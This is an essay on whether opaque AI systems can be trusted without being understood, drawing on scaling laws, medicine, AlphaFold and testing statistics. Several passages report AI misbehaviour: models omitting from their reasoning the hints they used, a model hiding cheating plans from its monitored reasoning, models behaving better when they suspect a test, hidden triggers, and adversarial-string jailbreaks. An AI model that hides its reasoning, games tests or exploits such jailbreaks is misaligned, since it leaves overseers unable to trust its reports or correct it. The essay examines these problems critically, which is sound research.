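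In 2025 Anthropic tested how often models report what influenced their answers. The researchers put hints about the answers into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet had evidently used a hint, it mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. That year, researchers at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on programming tasks. The model learned to leave the plan out of its reasoning and went on cheating.

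In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of its newest model had become harder to monitor. Forty researchers had warned about this sort of loss the year before. Researchers can still study the model's activations, so its reasoning isn't unknowable, but reading activations is much slower and less certain than reading English. If training caused the change, different training might reverse it, though a company may be reluctant to try if the more readable model is also weaker.

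## Whether AI systems can be relied on without being understood

Researchers cannot yet understand most of what happens inside a large network, so people who want to use one have to decide whether they need that understanding. Defenders of opaque AI often point out that scientists have never waited for full understanding. Physicists use quantum mechanics although they disagree about what it means, and doctors use anaesthetics that nobody can fully explain. Both comparisons are partly right, but physicists and AI researchers lack almost opposite kinds of understanding.

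### Quantum mechanics compared with a neural network

The basic rules of quantum mechanics fit on a page. A physicist can often use the Born rule, Schrödinger's equation and a description of the particles involved to calculate the result of an experiment that nobody has done. But physicists do not agree on what the wavefunction is, or whether it collapses.

Researchers have a complete description of the arithmetic in a neural network, but they have no short theory of what its parts do together. For example, nobody can work out from a page of equations whether a language model will ever reveal a password.

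Quantum mechanics also sets limits on what can happen. In Bell's test with two boxes, it implies that S can never exceed 2√2, whatever the experimenters put in the boxes. A hospital would like a similar guarantee about an AI system, for example that no input will make it recommend a fatal dose, but nobody can give one for a large language model.

Electrons are also all alike, so a measurement of one electron in a trap holds for every other. But even small neural networks that learned the same kind of addition turned out to use different methods. Companies also replace their language models every few months, and testers then have to recheck much of what they have learned.

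*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* compares AlphaFold, DeepMind's network for predicting protein shapes, with quantum mechanics on the grounds that people accept both because they predict well. They do, but a physicist can also state the theory she trusts and apply it to cases quite unlike those already tested, while a biologist who trusts AlphaFold has only its outputs. Anaesthetics are a closer comparison, because doctors use them without a compact theory of how they work.

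### Scaling laws

The nearest thing to a compact theory of language models is a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's average error to its size and the amount of text it learned from. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and fitted this power law to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. L is the loss, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

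For 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.084 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94.

With ten times as many of both, L falls to about 1.81, and the typical probability of the right token, e^(−L), rises from about 14% to 16%.

These forecasts can be good, though they are far less exact than predictions of the electron's magnetism. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. But the formula is a curve fitted to data, and nobody has derived its constants from anything more basic. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted it in 2024, they got about 1.82 for the constant E, and their version gives a loss of about 1.89 for the larger model instead of 1.81.

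Scaling laws predict the average loss, but users care about particular behaviours. OpenAI's report on GPT-4 describes a test in which models judge whether a bet that turned out badly was sensible given its odds. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 got nearly every case right, a reversal that the smooth loss curve did not indicate.

Rare behaviours hardly affect the average loss. Suppose a model becomes far more likely to write something harmful at one token in a million, and this changes the loss at that token by 5. The average loss changes by 0.000005, which nobody would notice. A model with a hidden trigger could therefore have almost exactly the loss that the scaling law predicts.

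### Trusting a reliable process

One way to defend the use of opaque systems is to say that people need evidence of reliability, not an account of every step. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, take this view of computer simulations that are essentially opaque in Humphreys's sense. They call it computational reliabilism, and it comes to this:

*If a person believes a result because a reliable computer simulation produced it, the belief is justified.*

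A simulation is reliable if it tends to give a high proportion of true results. The idea comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who used the example of an espresso machine. A good cup from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good too, but a lucky cup from a bad machine does not.

Durán and Formanek add that scientists need reasons for calling a simulation reliable, and they list four sources. Scientists can check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements. They can also see whether differently built models agree, look at how well the same techniques have worked before, and ask experts.

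Researchers simulated an influenza epidemic in Italy with two programs. One followed individual people, and the other followed whole populations linked by travel. Both predicted nearly the same timing for the epidemic's peak, but the population model predicted that a larger share of people would be infected, by 5% to 10%. This is a reason to trust the predicted timing more than the predicted size.

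Not all of these reasons carry over to neural networks. Engineers can compare a network's outputs with measurements, but they cannot check a language model's answers against equations, because nobody has written equations that define a good answer. Agreement between networks can also mislead. Three networks that each get 1% of questions wrong will all be wrong on one question in a million if their errors are independent, but on one in a hundred if they learned the same mistakes from the same text.

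In *Beyond Transparency*, Durán (2026) extends the view to neural networks and warns that high accuracy is not enough. He describes a network that Wu and Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 ID photographs to distinguish people convicted or wanted for crimes from other people. It scored 0.954, meaning that it would correctly rank a pair of photographs, one from each group, about 95% of the time. When the researchers assigned the labels at random and retrained the network, it did no better than chance. So the two sets of photographs did differ, but the difference need not have had anything to do with crime, as critics noticed that the non-criminals seemed to be smiling slightly.

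More photographs from the same sources would not have exposed this mistake. Durán therefore wants evidence of reliability to include the methods, expertise and research practices behind a system as well as its score. That is sensible, but it makes reliability harder to measure. He and Formanek had already admitted that they could not say where the chain of reliable processes ends.

In *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, Koskinen doubts that computational reliabilism or its existing rivals can fully account for trust in AI-based science. Scientists constantly depend on colleagues whose work they cannot check, but a colleague, unlike an opaque program, can take responsibility for her mistakes. The people who built the program may not know enough to take responsibility for it.

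### Accuracy and explanation in medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that accuracy can matter more than explanation. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* opposes doctors' straightforward use of opaque AI but calls London's argument the best objection to its own view. Doctors prescribe lithium for mood disorders although nobody yet knows why it helps, and they once prescribed aspirin without knowing how it worked. If that is acceptable, opacity alone is no reason to reject an AI system that makes better diagnoses than the alternatives.

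Explanations can also do harm when people trust them more than tests. For decades surgeons treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscles beneath it, because a theory of how the disease spreads made this seem necessary. Trials eventually showed that women who had smaller operations lived just as long.

But a system may accurately predict something other than what a doctor needs to know. In the 1990s researchers used hospital records to train several programs to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One program, whose rules people could read, had learned that asthma lowers the risk. The hospitals had been sending asthma patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment was saving them. The rule was correct for patients who received the usual care, but patients could have died if a doctor had used it to decide whom to send home.

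The most accurate program was a neural network, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule and others like it that they could not see. Checking its forecasts against more records from the same hospitals would have made it look accurate. A trial in which it guided treatment could have exposed the problem, but perhaps only after some patients had died. London's argument is therefore strongest when somebody has tested a system on the exact decision it will make, as doctors did with aspirin for heart attacks.

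Accuracy also does not settle whether a decision is fair. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that when hospitals divide scarce resources among patients, they need to be able to explain their decisions as well as get them right. Even if the system is right 99% of the time, a patient who loses her place in a queue may reasonably want to know why, and Anna may reasonably want the same kind of explanation about her loan.

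### Discovery and justification

The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene after dreaming of a snake eating its own tail. Nobody had to trust the dream, because chemists could test the structure. Philosophers call the stage at which scientists come up with an idea the context of discovery, and the stage at which they test it the context of justification. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that a neural network's opacity does no harm if scientists use the network only for discovery.

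His best example is from the mathematics of knots. Mathematicians describe a knot partly by geometric quantities and partly by algebraic ones, and some suspected a connection. In 2021 a team trained a network to predict an algebraic quantity, the signature σ, from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing, so there seemed to be something to find. The team then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. The mathematicians made a conjecture from these, found counterexamples, corrected it and proved that

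|2σ − slope| ≤ c × vol / inj³

for every knot of a certain kind. Here c is a constant, and slope, vol and inj are geometric quantities. The proof does not use the network, so nobody needs to understand the network to accept the theorem.

Duede also discusses a network that predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake. It scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the existing theory scored 0.583. By comparing the network's forecasts with known physical quantities, the researchers found three measures of stress that explained nearly all of the forecasts. In 2019 two other researchers reached the same score with a model that had only two adjustable numbers, compared with more than 13,000 in the network. This supports Duede's point, since seismologists could keep the insight and discard the network.

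Mizrahi, in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction*, turns this into a rule. He says that until people can explain opaque systems, scientists should use them only for discovery, never for justification, and "the computer said so" should carry no weight. This seems too strict, because a program that has passed many blind tests has a record of success, which Kekulé's dreams lacked, and that record is some evidence for its next output. Duede accepts that such records provide support, though he says the support usually falls short of what most sciences demand.

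### AlphaFold as a test case

By 2020, experimenters had determined about 170,000 protein structures, often after years of work. AlphaFold has since predicted more than 200 million from the sequence of amino acids that make up each protein.

Biologists have unusually good ways to check AlphaFold's predictions. *AI revolutions in biology* describes an assessment, held every two years since 1994, in which researchers try to predict protein structures that experimenters have recently worked out but not yet made public, so no program can have memorised them. AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, so biologists know which parts to treat with caution. *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (Schliesser, 2026) reports the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI tools for mathematics do not rate their own confidence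 accurately.

Some scientists use AlphaFold as Duede recommends. In X-ray crystallography, a detector records how strongly a crystal scatters X-rays in each direction but loses the phases of the waves, which the scientist also needs. She can recover them by starting with a model close to the true structure. *AlphaFold two years on* reports that AlphaFold's predictions have worked as starting models even where every known structure had failed. She can then use the X-ray data to see where the prediction is wrong.

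Other scientists take a predicted structure from the database and build on it without checking it by experiment. Duede cites protein structure prediction as a case in which opacity does hinder justification, because nobody can examine the network's reasons. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* (Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues, 2023) concludes that the predictions speed up experiments but do not replace them. That is good advice for anyone who needs exact details. In drug research, a wrong structure usually wastes time and money rather than hurting patients, because scientists test the resulting molecules in the laboratory.

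AlphaFold does not explain how a protein folds. Mizrahi quotes a group of protein scientists who compare using it to skipping to the last scene of a film: "we know how it ends, but we don't know why". *Many Ways Out* reviews decades of experiments and rejects the old assumption that a protein simply switches between folded and unfolded. The final shape does not reveal the stages in between. Many proteins also need more than one shape to work. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* notes that AlphaFold accurately predicts only the closed form of adenylate kinase, an enzyme that opens and closes.

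*The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* rightly says that AlphaFold has solved the basic form of the problem, getting from a protein's sequence to its shape, for most proteins. It is also right that AlphaFold has not solved the whole problem, because it cannot work out how a protein reaches that shape or how it changes afterwards.

*The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* reaches the more surprising conclusion that science now knows a principle of protein folding that no human being can access. It argues that AlphaFold's untested predictions are scientific knowledge, and that a prediction counts as such only if it follows from a principle that is itself scientific knowledge. But the paper assumes for the sake of argument that AlphaFold contains such a principle, and admits that the network may rely on shortcuts instead. It is simpler to say that biologists have good evidence for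 the shapes of most proteins and still don't know the principle, if there is one.

### What a clean test record proves

The case for relying on a system without understanding it therefore depends heavily on testing. Suppose that a system fails on a fraction p of cases, and that testers try n cases chosen independently at random. The chance that they see no failures is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

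(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%.

For a system that people rarely use, a failure rate of 0.03% may be good enough. But a chatbot that answers 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times daily. To bring the limit down to one failure in a billion, testers would need three billion trials without a failure. The limit also holds only if testers recognise every failure. If they miss half, it doubles to 6/n.

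The calculation assumes that future cases resemble the tests. Suppose 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, and the system always fails on them. The true failure rate is then at least 1%, more than 30 times the limit, and more tests of the old kind would never reveal it. The pneumonia programs would have been given untested cases like these as soon as hospitals changed their treatment because of the forecasts. AlphaFold, which learned mostly from standard structures, is less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

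Random testing gives less assurance when somebody is trying to make the system fail. Suppose one request in a million gets a dangerous answer. Ten thousand random tests would miss it 99% of the time, but an attacker who tries a million variants has about a 63% chance of finding one. Attackers can also search more efficiently. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used the weights of open models to find strings of odd characters that made the models obey harmful requests, and some of the strings also worked on commercial models whose weights were secret. An attacker who finds a request that works can keep using it, so the average failure rate is a poor guide to how often he will succeed.

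### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model may detect signs that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, reported on training intended to stop models from secretly breaking rules. For OpenAI's model o3, the rate of such covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models sometimes wrote in their chain of thought that they were probably being tested. In one experimental training run, the share of cases with such remarks rose from 2% to 20.6%. The researchers also found that models broke the rules less often when they took the situation for a test, and more often when they took it for real. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred because the models thought they were being tested.

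Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had mentioned that it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations in Anthropic's automated audits. When the researchers weakened the activations that seemed to represent this suspicion, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, though generally no more than earlier models. In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to formally assess Claude Opus 4.6. The model had mentioned being evaluated so often in early testing that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its behaviour without far more work.

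These figures include only the suspicions that models write down, so they don't measure how often a model recognises a test without mentioning it. Such unmentioned recognition can greatly affect the limit given by the 3/n rule. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of 10,000 tests, the other 8,000 are still informative, and the limit rises only from 0.03% to about 0.04%. If it recognises 99.9%, only ten tests are informative, and the testers can conclude only that it fails less than about 26% of the time when it does not suspect a test.

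Regulators have met this problem with ordinary machines. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during the tests. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the difference by measuring emissions during normal driving. Developers can likewise monitor a model in real use, although they then find some failures only after the harm has happened. They can also make tests more realistic, but a more capable model may be better at spotting the remaining differences between tests and real use.

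### Which of the conditions AI systems meet

Four conditions let anaesthetists and engineers rely on things they did not fully understand: the patterns were stable, they had some idea of the limits, they knew how large the errors were, and somebody could notice a failure in time. AlphaFold meets most of these conditions. Its weights stay the same until DeepMind releases a new version, its confidence scores give some warning of its limits, and blind tests measure its errors. Researchers can also correct a prediction by experiment before anybody gets hurt.

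The bank's network is also stable, but the bank cannot see all of the network's errors. The bank finds out if Anna gets a loan and fails to repay it, but if she is refused, nobody learns whether she would have repaid, so the bank's records don't show which refusals were mistakes. The bank could estimate how many were by lending to a few rejected applicants chosen at random, which would cost some money.

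A general-purpose language model meets fewer of the conditions. With fixed weights, it is more consistent than any patient's body until the company replaces it. But people use it for almost anything, so nobody can say where its tested range ends, and its answers may sound equally sure whether they are right or wrong. Whether anyone notices a failure in time depends on the job. A programmer can run the code it writes, and a proof checker can confirm a theorem without anyone having to trust the model that proved it. No similar check exists for advice about a marriage or a country's foreign policy, where the results may take years to appear and have many other causes.

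Giving a system the power to act can remove a check that used to catch its errors. Wood and Rebera imagine a camera system that wrongly flags an unarmed man as a threat. A guard who has to look at the video before anyone acts can see that the man has no weapon, but if the system controls a gun, it may kill him before anyone looks. A language model that sends payments or changes files by itself creates a similar risk, because it can make thousands of mistakes before a person sees the first one.

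Schliesser expects checking to become more expensive as AI takes over the easier problems, because the remaining answers need highly skilled people to check them. Companies could use other AI systems to check the answers, but the 3/n rule applies to those systems too. Two systems trained on similar data may also make the same mistakes, so the checker could approve the errors it was supposed to catch.
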